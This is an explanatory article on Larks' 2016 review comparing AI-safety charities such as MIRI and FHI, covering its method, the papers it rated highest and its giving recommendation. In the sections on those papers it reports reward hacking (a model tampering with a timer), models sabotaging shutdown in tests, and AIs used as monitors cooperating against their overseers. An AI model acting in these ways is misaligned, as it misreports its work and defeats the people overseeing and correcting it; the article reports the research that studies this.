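# Larks' 2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison

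## What was the post, and how did it compare charities?

*2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* is a long post that a writer using the name Larks published on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2016. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and time. Larks had read a year's research on existential risk from artificial intelligence and used it to compare the charities that produced it. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically worsens humanity's prospects. Larks wrote for readers who had already chosen AI risk as their cause and wanted to know which group to give to.

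Few people had needed to ask that before. *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2016 as the year when Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area. A donor with a modest sum to give that winter would have come across roughly these groups:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, did mainly mathematical work. Its agent foundations research asks how an ideal reasoner should learn, decide and reason about itself.
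- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did outreach and distributed Elon Musk's $10 million gift for AI safety research.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was at Cambridge University.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) was a very small research group under Seth Baum and Tony Barrett.
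- The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, had opened that August.
- The Global Priorities Project did strategy and policy research in Oxford, often with FHI.
- AI Impacts studied strategic questions, especially when advanced AI might arrive.
- OpenAI was a research company with a reported $1 billion in pledges, so small gifts would hardly matter to it.

Open Philanthropy had assessed MIRI, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI had explained his own donation to MIRI, but neither said much about the alternatives. Larks had found nobody who compared the organisations with each other. Commenting on the copy of *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* on LessWrong, a related forum, one reader wrote that this was "exactly the problem I've been debating recently".

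Anyone who looks the post up may find it under the wrong year. The forum's archive dates it to 13 December 2016, and on the 14th Larks added a section on AI Impacts and corrected some typos. Larks later said that these reviews usually aimed for mid-December, in time for the American season of charitable giving. But the web address contains "2017", and the bibliography of the next year's edition also lists the post as a 2017 review. One of the first commenters asked why the title had "2017" in it, so most likely Larks first put that year in the title, the forum built the address from it, and the address stayed the same when the title was corrected.

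### From papers to a price

Larks likened the job to that of GiveWell, which compares global health charities for donors, and that of a securities analyst, who compares companies for investors. GiveWell can estimate years of life gained and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can observe how much a theorem lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Larks admitted that the comparison therefore had to rest on judgement.

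Larks based the comparison on papers from December 2015 to November 2016, including the previous December to cover a full year because the December 2016 papers were not out yet. The bibliography has more than sixty entries, a few of them older works for reference. One year's papers are a noisy sample of what a group can do, and Larks could only hope that output did not vary too much from year to year.

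Larks then considered how much each paper contributed, for instance to strategic thinking about AI or to the problem of how an AI should act under moral uncertainty. Larks also considered how replaceable the paper was, meaning how likely it was that someone with no interest in safety would have done the work anyway. Replaceability matters because the value of a donation is the difference it makes. A useful paper that an ordinary machine-learning lab would have produced a few months later adds little, and a more speculative one may add more if nobody else would write it. Larks commented on each paper but gave no scores or weights for either criterion, so readers can dispute the judgments but cannot recompute the result.

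Most papers had several authors, often from different institutions, so Larks had to decide how to assign credit. Larks started from the convention that the first author has done most of the work, and favoured a specialist risk group over a university where an author belonged to both. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* had a lead author from the Australian National University, so MIRI got only partial credit. But Larks applied the convention loosely. *Safely Interruptible Agents* has Laurent Orseau of DeepMind as first author and Stuart Armstrong of FHI as second, yet Larks introduced it as one of Armstrong's two notable papers of the year. Larks also saw the objection that discounting outside co-authors penalises a group for drawing new people into the field. The objection has some force, since Larks elsewhere called collaborations like the one with Orseau "incredibly valuable".

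Larks compared each group's output for the year with its spending, which gives average cost-effectiveness, or output per dollar spent. Spending ranged from about $170,000 at GCRI to about $1.75 million at MIRI. Several groups also worked on other dangers, but Larks compared only their AI research with their whole budgets. That is the right comparison for a donor who cares only about AI, because part of an unrestricted gift to such a group will pay for work on nuclear war or food supply. Larks told readers who value the other work to add some credit for it.

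But a gift pays for the next piece of work, so the donor needs to know marginal cost-effectiveness, the extra output that the next dollar would buy. Larks had no formula for deriving this from average cost-effectiveness, only a set of considerations. One was the ability to grow. Larks thought that very small organisations have founders who will work for almost nothing and no trouble coordinating, but lose these advantages as they expand. Larger organisations have already lost them. Larks therefore favoured "either very small or relatively large organisations", which is puzzling, since the reasoning supports only the large ones.

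Larks also considered reputation. Larks counted at least two serious publicity failures by effective altruist organisations but did not name them, and a commenter asked which they were. Larks urged risk groups to keep senior staff out of political controversy. Larks mentioned past financial trouble but mostly set it aside. MIRI had lost money to a former employee's theft in 2009, but it seemed unfair to Larks to penalise a group for such an event, because donors mostly hear about them at groups that are old or that they know well. Larks also asked all the groups, as an analyst might, for a short yearly document with their goals, their progress on the previous year's goals, and a table of three years' income and spending.

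### What the choices leave out

Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers because doing so keeps organisations accountable, and added that if researchers' skill is all that matters, it hardly matters which organisation employs them. A donor who followed researchers instead, and admired *Logical Induction*, MIRI's largest result of the year, might fund its lead author, Scott Garrabrant. But if output depends on the researcher, an organisation's record is a poor guide once that researcher leaves. Jessica Taylor, an author on five of the works in the 2016 bibliography, had left MIRI by the time of the 2017 edition, in which Larks expressed regret at her departure. Still, a small gift does not cover a salary, so most small donors need an organisation to pool their money.

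Counting papers leaves out blog posts, outreach and conferences. Larks said this was mostly to save time, and in the next edition said that such work was hard to measure. The approach most underrates groups whose main product isn't papers. Larks came to think that FLI's real work was building consensus among AI researchers, for example by getting many leading ones to sign an open letter, and found that very hard to assess. A year later, MIRI offered results posted on its research forum as major achievements of 2017. Larks chose to wait for finished papers, but warned that a reader who counted the posts would see MIRI's research possibly speeding up, while the papers alone suggested a decline. Outsiders can hardly evaluate work that nobody has written up properly, but that doesn't show the work is less valuable.

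The method also favours groups with a track record. Larks accepted this because many of the new groups had enough money to run for a few years, after which donors would have something to judge. Larks also argued that if a large first endowment produced no research, a bit more money was unlikely to help, except in the view of donors who believe in sharp thresholds, where $6 million attracts a critical mass of talent and $5.9 million does not. This reasoning works for a well-endowed newcomer such as Russell's centre, but it doesn't cover a new group without an endowment, which can't build a track record until someone funds it without one. In 2017 Larks addressed this case, saying that people with close knowledge should fund new groups first and the wider public should come in later, as happens when a start-up lists its shares.

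Among papers, Larks valued mathematics highly because new theorems add to the old ones and others can build on them, whereas a new survey of the field's problems tends to replace the last one. Theorems are also a credible sign of quality to both donors and mainstream researchers. "Mankind cannot live on strategy white papers alone," Larks wrote. Some of the year's papers did not fit this reasoning neatly. MIRI published several on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that one has not had the time or computing power to work out. By MIRI's account, *Logical Induction* had basically superseded at least one of them within months. Larks did not follow the mathematics of another, so donors could not always use theorems to judge quality. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Larks called arguably the best paper of the year, was largely a survey.

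Larks's last choice was a disagreement with Open Philanthropy, which had asked to focus on papers by MIRI's recent hires because new donations would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake and used another stock market analogy to explain why. A company can "buy growth" to hide the decline of its core business, and a charity can likewise hire productive people while its founders slow down. In an invented example, five researchers write ten papers a year. The group hires two more, who write four, but the original five slip to eight. The new hires seem to add four papers, but the donor's money has bought only two, because the group's total output has risen from ten to twelve.

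The right comparison depends on whether hiring changes what the existing staff do. If it doesn't, Open Philanthropy's approach measures the effect of the marginal dollar directly, unlike Larks' average. Otherwise, the donor has to compare total output before and after the hiring, which takes several years of data, and Larks had only one. The suspicion rested on an impression that a number of effective altruist organisations had grown faster than their output. When a commenter asked which ones, no one in the thread gave a list.

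### Policy and public outreach

Larks gave little weight to political work, and not only because it is hard to measure. The post first made the case for regulation. Risk from AI is a negative externality, a cost that developers impose on everyone else, and economists have standard remedies for those, such as taxes and liability. Irreversible harm might even justify outright regulation. Larks nonetheless thought the political route was a mistake. Officials consult outside experts when making policy on technical subjects, and are lobbied by them, so "no useful policy will be enacted" until leading machine-learning researchers agree there is a problem.

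Pushing early could also delay that agreement. Researchers might take safety advocates for another uninformed movement, like the opponents of genetically modified food, and the subject might become polarized, as climate change had. People who see safety law as a burden to evade would be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the law might not work. The only field Larks could think of where scientists were fairly content with strict safety rules was nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised the alarm were scientists. Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public is "probably negative in expectation".

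Most of this argument is about lobbying, so it supports a conclusion about the public only while AI remains a technical subject. Larks exempted issues on which the general population holds strong views, and the premise about experts would no longer apply if AI became one of them.

One commenter replied that the argument makes more sense if humanity is on or near a winning path. The commenter was more pessimistic, so favoured taking more risk for a higher reward, and thought success would require a good part of the population to understand AI and its dangers. Larks' claim was about the average result, so a preference for risk does not by itself answer it, but pessimism does change the average. If the chance of a good outcome is 5 percent, a campaign that backfires can reduce it by at most five points, while one that works might add far more. If the chance is 80 percent, a campaign can add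 at most 20 points and could lose many more. The two also disagreed on the factual question of whether safety depends mainly on persuading a small number of researchers.

In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators acted before there was full agreement on regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted oversight of the most powerful models in July 2026, but disagreed on whether government alone should have the final say. Larks' prediction was too strong if such laws count as useful, but the nuclear comparison has held up, since people inside the field were among those asking for rules.

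Larks' view of regulation seems to have shifted. In *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a later plan for frontier developers, Larks proposed a regulator that would cap the size of training runs, raise the cap on a fixed schedule, and test new models before companies could sell them. Replying to comments, Larks said the plan was meant to give people who complained of not knowing what to push for an option less destructive to anyone's interests than a total pause. Larks still doubted regulators' competence, and nothing in the plan retracts the warning about public outreach. MIRI, whose researchers wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has moved further.

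### Ties to the groups under review

Larks sharply criticized other evaluators' conflicts of interest. He found the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI "painful to read", because he thought analysts and their subjects should not share a house or date each other's coworkers. He also thought Cotton-Barratt's gift to MIRI was little evidence of how MIRI compared with FHI, because Cotton-Barratt was an FHI researcher and could not properly donate to his own employer.

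Larks also had ties, which the post listed at the end: an internship at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, a very brief spell of volunteering at Giving What We Can, a past job application to FHI, and personal friends at many of the groups. MIRI and FHI were also the two main recommendations. These ties are weaker than the ones Larks complained about, and readers can check the reasoning on individual papers for bias. But they are ties of the same kind, and the comparison depends on one person's judgement. Larks sent drafts to MIRI, FHI, FLI, the Global Priorities Project, CSER and GCRI, which gave the groups a chance to correct errors and to plead their case. CSER was too busy with its annual conference to respond. Three other people helped review the text.

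Larks had no friends at GCRI, and so suggested in 2017 that readers worried about bias give that group extra weight as a rough correction. The problem grew over the years, and when Larks (2022) announced the end of the series in *Larks's Quick takes*, the reasons included "a lot of conflicts of interests".

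## Which papers did it rate highest, and what do they show?

Larks listed five works as the most valuable of the year. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a research agenda for ordinary machine-learning labs. Three others are mathematics about reasoners that have to think about themselves or each other: *Logical Induction*, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, and a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The fifth is about interruptibility, which means that operators can stop a learning system without it learning to avoid or seek being stopped.

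### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of a machine-learning system. They thought that talk of superintelligence made the discussion needlessly speculative. They used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once:

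- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean, and its objective doesn't mention vases.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but people have no time to check every such decision.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
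- **Distributional shift:** habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Much of the paper describes possible fixes and explains why the simple versions fail. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise any change from the room's starting state, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things. The designer might instead penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a standard measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. The robot might also destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

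The paper that Larks thought arguably the year's best came from outside the charities under review. In the 2017 edition, Larks counted about 95 papers that responded to that paper's call, though it is less clear how many were written because of it. Larks discussed one of them, on safe exploration, and noted that it largely extended someone else's earlier method. Larks also worried that work which fixes local safety faults but leaves the big problems alone "probably accelerates unsafe human-level AI". The 95 papers are therefore better evidence of attention than of reduced risk.

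Later papers continued to use the list of problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of them into small test environments, where standard agents learned to maximise the visible reward but failed when it differed from what the designers wanted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and organised its account of AI safety around the same five headings.

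Larks listed reward hacking among the problems that researchers had neglected in 2016. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and it has. METR, a group that tests AI models, gave an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the timer so that the program only appeared fast.

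### Logical Induction

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and under the laws of probability a conclusion can't be less probable than the statement it follows from. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't computed it would sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10 percent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a condition that makes such estimates reasonable.

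"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every statement in a formal language, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow theorem-prover releases proofs over time. Traders are strategies that see the price history and place orders. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its computing time can grow only as a fixed power of the number of days, so no trader can work everything out. A trader exploits the market if its holdings could become worth unlimited amounts while its possible losses stay below a fixed limit, judged each day by what the theorem-prover has shown so far. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

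For example, suppose each statement in a list says that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. The positions grow so fast that nobody can compute a digit by the day its statement comes up, and no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance. If the market prices the statements at 30 cents, a trader can sell a hundred shares for $30. When the digits become known, about ten of the shares pay out $1 each, leaving the trader a $20 profit. By keeping the stakes small and letting old bets settle first, the trader can repeat this forever with a limited sum at risk. If the price is 2 cents, the trader buys instead and gains about 8 cents a share. The opportunity disappears only near 10 cents, so a logical inductor's prices must approach that value.

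The same reasoning applies to any pattern that an efficient trader could use. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor will learn to expect one of these three outputs from each new run, long before the run finishes.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist. They required each trader's orders to change smoothly with prices, so that some set of prices always leaves the trader with nothing to buy or sell. Their algorithm finds such prices for a combination of traders and adds more traders every day. The smoothness also deals with a paradoxical statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at or above it would profit at any price. If the orders must change gradually, the trader does nothing at some price between those where it buys and those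 where it sells.

The algorithm is impractical, as its inventors acknowledged. It wastes computing power and has no method for choosing which questions are worth working on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they don't show whether today's price for a particular statement is any good. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, presents the criterion as a "partial solution".

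Larks called *Logical Induction* "a very impressive paper" because so many desirable properties follow from one condition. Larks hoped that others could prove more about a reasoner that meets this condition before anyone could build one. The paper is more a theory of good reasoning than a way to build a reasoner. It also helped MIRI win a large grant in 2017.

### Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources

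Löb's theorem is about what a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. Write □p for "p is provable". The theorem is

□(□p → p) → □p

In words, if the system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can prove p itself. This is surprising because the quoted statement seems harmless. For example, a system that could prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then it is true" could also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A consistent system can therefore prove such a statement about p only if it can prove p anyway.

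Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Critch considered players that are programs able to read each other's code. Earlier researchers had studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but adding a comment to one copy's code ends the cooperation. Critch studied FairBot, which searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

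It seems that two FairBots must defect, since each needs the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and at first none gave the right answer for the right reason. If k is large enough, both cooperate. Let p be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate:

1. If p has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so p is true. This follows from reading the code.
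2. A standard technique for self-reference yields a statement ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a short proof, then p".
3. Suppose ψ has a short proof. Then there is also a fairly short proof that ψ has a short proof. Together these give a proof of p within the limit, so by step 1 p is true.
4. Step 3 has just proved "if ψ has a short proof, then p", which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ has a proof, and if that proof is short enough, p follows.

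Critch mainly had to check the lengths of the proofs. One general proof covers all large values of k, and adapting it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, so for large k the proof fits within the limit. FairBot is also hard to exploit, because a sound proof system contains no proof that a defector will cooperate. The result extends to programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof that the other will.

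Larks called this "a cool and substantive result", useful for agents that must reason about others as powerful as themselves or more so. Larks also saw a danger in it, because some schemes for getting useful work out of untrustworthy AIs set them against each other, and the theorem shows how the AIs might cooperate instead. Larks was not sure MIRI would agree. The worry is more practical now that developers use some models to monitor others. But FairBot's proofs are about a few lines of code, and nobody can prove anything comparable about a neural network with billions of learned parameters. The theorem shows that such cooperation is possible in principle, but it is not evidence that current models can do it.

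### A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem

Agents that can't read each other's code have to learn from each other's behaviour. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy it thinks the others might use, and updates it as the game goes on. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that in a repeated game such agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Their proof requires each prior to give some probability to what the others actually do, a condition called the "grain of truth". But the others are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs, so the set of strategies the agents consider must include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

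*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of a set of strategies that contains the best response to any beliefs about which of them the opponent is using. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, then defects from then on. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers, so two equally powerful agents cannot consider each other.

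They can't solve this by simulating each other either. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that simulation fails when two programs each need the other's output. A perfect predictor would also lead to a contradiction, since someone could write a program that looks up its own predicted output and does the opposite.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids both problems. A program can ask it whether a given program, even one that uses the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. If a program asks whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The definition allows either answer at exactly half, so there is no contradiction. Programs that use the oracle can thus hold beliefs about all such programs, including themselves, and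 find best responses that are also programs of this kind. An ordinary computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but cannot compute how close the approximation is.

Agents that don't know what game they are playing can still get stuck with a poor strategy. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues described a case where the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds and could easily do better, but under its prior any other play will very probably end all future reward, so it never tries one. Their remedy was Thompson sampling, which makes an agent explore enough to learn. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true.

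Larks found the mathematics "pretty impressive" and the result useful, because AIs will have to reason about other AIs. The central idea that Larks praised has held up, but the 2016 paper claimed slightly too much. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues wrote that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, because it had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. Leike and Taylor co-wrote the new paper, which supplies the missing solution for Bayesian players in known repeated games.

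### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying in boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, the operators stop the robot and bring it inside. The robot may then learn that going outside brings little reward and stay in even in dry weather. Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

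Two standard learning algorithms differ on this. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s, and after each step they move the estimate towards a target. Let r be the reward just received, s′ the new situation and γ the weight on later rewards:

- **Q-learning** uses r + γ × the highest Q(s′, b) among all available actions b.
- **Sarsa** uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

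In an example with invented numbers, sorting is worth 6 and carrying is worth 10, but the operators interrupt half of the trips outside, and interrupted trips earn nothing. With γ set to 1, Q-learning values going outside at 10, because its target uses the best next action whether or not the operators allowed it. Sarsa averages 10 and 0 and values going outside at 5, so the system stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong change Sarsa to compute the target from an action that the system would have chosen without the interruption.

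Larks hoped that interruptible systems would buy time, but was less sure of this research after reading Armstrong's two papers. The papers seemed to cover only interruptions during training, and their methods did not stop an AI from predicting an interruption or trying to prevent it. Larks was right to doubt this, because the result concerns the values that a system learns from its rewards and offers no protection against a system that reads about a coming shutdown and plans around it.

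Later models have done this in tests. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere, and in some set-ups the rate reached 97 percent. The reason is less clear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), and the resistance disappeared when they told the models plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models were confused about which instruction came first, more than that they were trying to preserve themselves.

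### What a generalist could judge

Larks could not check all of this mathematics. Larks admitted to not following one MIRI paper, *Inductive Coherence*, and was pessimistic about being able to judge Leike's future work. Larks calling a proof impressive doesn't mean Larks had checked it, and a generalist would be unlikely to find a fault like the gap in the grain of truth paper. For the mathematical papers, donors were mostly getting a judgement about whether the problem mattered and whether the result, if correct, would help.

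Larks was better at assessing papers where the difficulty was conceptual. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, led by Owain Evans of FHI, describes a model for inferring what people value from what they do, allowing for false beliefs and the pull of immediate rewards. Larks thought this was some of the best work on the subject, but objected that the model had too many free parameters. It could show which combinations of bias and value would explain a person's actions, but not which one was correct.

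Suppose a man on a diet buys a doughnut. He may care more about his health and have given in to temptation, or he may care more about doughnuts. A machine designed to help him should keep doughnuts away in the first case and fetch them in the second. Watching him buy more doughnuts won't show which is true, because each purchase fits both explanations. Evans and colleagues surveyed people and found that the model's inferences matched theirs, but this may only mean that the model's assumptions resemble people's own.

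Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a general form of the objection in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They showed that many combinations of values and biases fit any given behaviour, and that choosing the simplest doesn't reliably identify the right one. A machine therefore also needs assumptions about how people go wrong, which it cannot get from behaviour alone.

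## What did it say about each organisation, and where did it recommend giving?

MIRI produced two of the five works that Larks rated highest and shared credit for a third. FHI shared credit for a fourth with DeepMind. Both groups therefore had a clear lead before Larks considered money.

### MIRI and FHI

MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016, up from $1.65 million the year before. Larks valued it mainly because hardly anyone else would do the same research, even among people who cared about safety. But the research was abstract and rarely useful in existing systems, so funding it took "considerable belief in their long-term vision".

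Larks had reservations about some of MIRI's papers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* turned an older argument, that an AI with almost any goal would not leave humans alone, into simple mathematics. Larks liked it but saw nothing in it to build on. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* modelled values as concepts that people form from experiences such as hunger and pain. Larks doubted that this would lead to the correct model.

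In 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend more of its time on machine learning, alongside agent foundations. Larks thought this was possibly a mistake, because ordinary machine-learning researchers could do such work and it seemed to be outside the expertise of MIRI's staff. Larks conceded that those researchers had mostly not done it. The new direction had not yet produced any papers to judge.

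FHI spent £1.1 million, which Larks converted to about $1.38 million. Its research was more varied than MIRI's and covered strategy, interruptibility and how a machine might learn what people value. Larks particularly valued FHI's collaboration with DeepMind, which went beyond one paper. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016), researchers from the two groups met every week and held a monthly seminar, alternating between Oxford and London.

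Larks also praised Nick Bostrom's paper on the costs and benefits of doing AI research openly. Much of it seemed obvious once read, but Larks thought that collecting enough obvious points could produce something valuable. Larks feared that people who wanted to set up open AI groups would ignore it.

FHI's roughly 24 staff and associates also worked on biotechnology, the ethics of the far future and plans for an institute for effective altruism, so a donation would fund more than AI research.

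### The other groups

GCRI spent about $170,000 in 2016, up from $98,000 in 2015. Larks discussed two of its papers on AI. In one, Seth Baum considered how to promote safety without alienating the people who build AI, and warned that talk of an "arms race" works against a culture of safety. Larks said this paper had significantly changed their thinking. In the other, Tony Barrett and Baum drew up a tree of the events that could lead to an AI catastrophe. Larks did not expect anyone in industry to write either paper. Baum had said that one of GCRI's main strengths was dealing with officials and other interested parties, but Larks found that hard to assess from outside.

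CSER had announced its founding in 2012, yet in December 2016 Larks found no published research on its website. CSER told Larks it had several papers in peer review that it could not share yet. It had also struggled to hire. Larks gave it credit for helping to win £10 million for a second research centre in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but wondered whether that centre would have the same trouble. Larks advised CSER to publish without waiting for peer review, so that donors could consider it in future.

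Larks first planned to judge the research funded by grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and read more than 26 of the resulting papers. An anonymous board of AI researchers chose the projects, and many were more short-term than a donor worried about existential risk might want. The long-term projects were mostly at organisations such as MIRI and FHI, which donors could fund directly. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) supports this, as it lists *Logical Induction*, Critch's paper on Löb's theorem and *Safely Interruptible Agents* among the papers from its grants. Larks found exceptions, including a paper by Jacob Steinhardt and others on getting useful work from unreliable helpers, which donors could have supported only through FLI.

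Larks therefore decided that FLI's main work was building consensus. That could well have been where FLI made the most difference, even though 84 percent of the $2.6 million it spent in 2016 went to AI research grants and only 13 percent, or about $340,000, went to outreach and conferences. The grant money came largely from Elon Musk's gift, and persuading researchers costs less than employing them. But without an estimate of how much difference the consensus-building made, Larks could not compare it with MIRI's theorems.

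The Centre for Effective Altruism, a larger charity, had absorbed the Global Priorities Project. If a donor earmarked $1,000 for the project, the centre could spend $1,000 less of its own money on it, leaving the project no better off. The centre once had a policy that partly prevented this, but had dropped it. The project wrote its notable papers of the year with FHI, including one on why society does too little to protect people from rare, large disasters. Larks thought this paper was sound economics but more likely to help with biosecurity than AI. If the project's supporters gave to FHI instead, the project's researchers might end up working there.

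Three more groups did not need the money. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had over $5 million and no track record yet, and OpenAI had a billion dollars in pledges. AI Impacts had a grant from FLI and apparently wasn't seeking more money at the time. Larks liked AI Impacts' work, especially an estimate that the world's computers could run only a fairly small number of emulated human brains, but thought the group published too little.

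Larks declined to rate three organisations that trained people, gave careers advice or raised funds, preferring "to say nothing rather than do a bad job". One of them, the Center for Applied Rationality, had a good claim to have helped AI safety. Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, said that MIRI would not have made at least one of its hires without the Center. Larks pointed out that MIRI now said it was short of money, so without that person it would presumably have hired its next-best candidate sooner.

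### Choosing between MIRI and FHI

Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful than that MIRI's would, because FHI's addressed the problem more directly. FHI had also spent less. But Larks thought MIRI's work was less replaceable, and would matter more if MIRI was right about what safe AI requires.

Larks put no numbers on any of this, but an invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose FHI's work has a 40 percent chance of being useful and MIRI's has 15 percent, but MIRI's would be worth four times as much, and that others would have done a tenth of FHI's work anyway and none of MIRI's. FHI scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and MIRI scores 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. Dividing each score by the organisation's spending in millions of dollars gives 0.26 for FHI and 0.34 for MIRI. MIRI stays ahead unless its chance of being useful falls below about 11 percent.

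Replaceability is only a weak reason to prefer MIRI to FHI in this example, since Larks called FHI "already pretty irreplaceable" as well. Anyone who prefers MIRI has to do so mostly because they believe its work would matter far more if it succeeded, and that it had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

Larks recommended giving to both MIRI and FHI, "but somewhat biased towards the former", and also planned a smaller personal donation to GCRI. Larks encoded the recommendation in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could first reach their own conclusions.

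The post stops short of working out a cost per paper. The sum is easy to do from its figures, counting only the papers on AI that it discusses under each group:

| Group | 2016 spending | AI papers discussed | Spending per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRI | $170,000 | 2 | $85,000 |
| MIRI | $1,750,000 | 8 | $219,000 |
| FHI | $1,380,000 | 5 | $276,000 |

MIRI's eight papers include the grain of truth paper, which was joint work, but not a paper by Australian researchers that grew out of a workshop MIRI sponsored. FHI's five papers leave out its policy work with the Global Priorities Project. Some of these choices are debatable, but GCRI would still have the lowest cost per paper even if it had written only one.

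So Larks cannot have ranked the groups by papers per dollar. Larks also thought GCRI's papers were hard to replace, so the ranking must have depended mostly on how much Larks thought each paper mattered. Counting only Larks's five favourite papers moves GCRI from first place to last, because it has none of them. With half credit for shared work, MIRI has two and a half, at $700,000 per paper, and FHI has half of one, at a rate of $2.76 million per paper. Five papers are too few to support a precise ranking, but on this count MIRI's lead over FHI is much larger than "somewhat biased" suggests.

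### Neural networks and MIRI's plan

Larks thought general AI would quite likely arrive by a route that made MIRI's plan unworkable, for example "if the answer is just to add enough layers to your neural net". Today's leading systems are neural networks, and much of their progress since 2016 has come from making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power.

The number of layers mattered little. Microsoft researchers built an image-recognition network with 152 layers in 2015, while OpenAI's GPT-3, a far larger language model from 2020, had 96. Developers also needed a new design, the transformer, and later trained models by rewarding good answers. Larks's example was too simple, but it involved the right kind of system.

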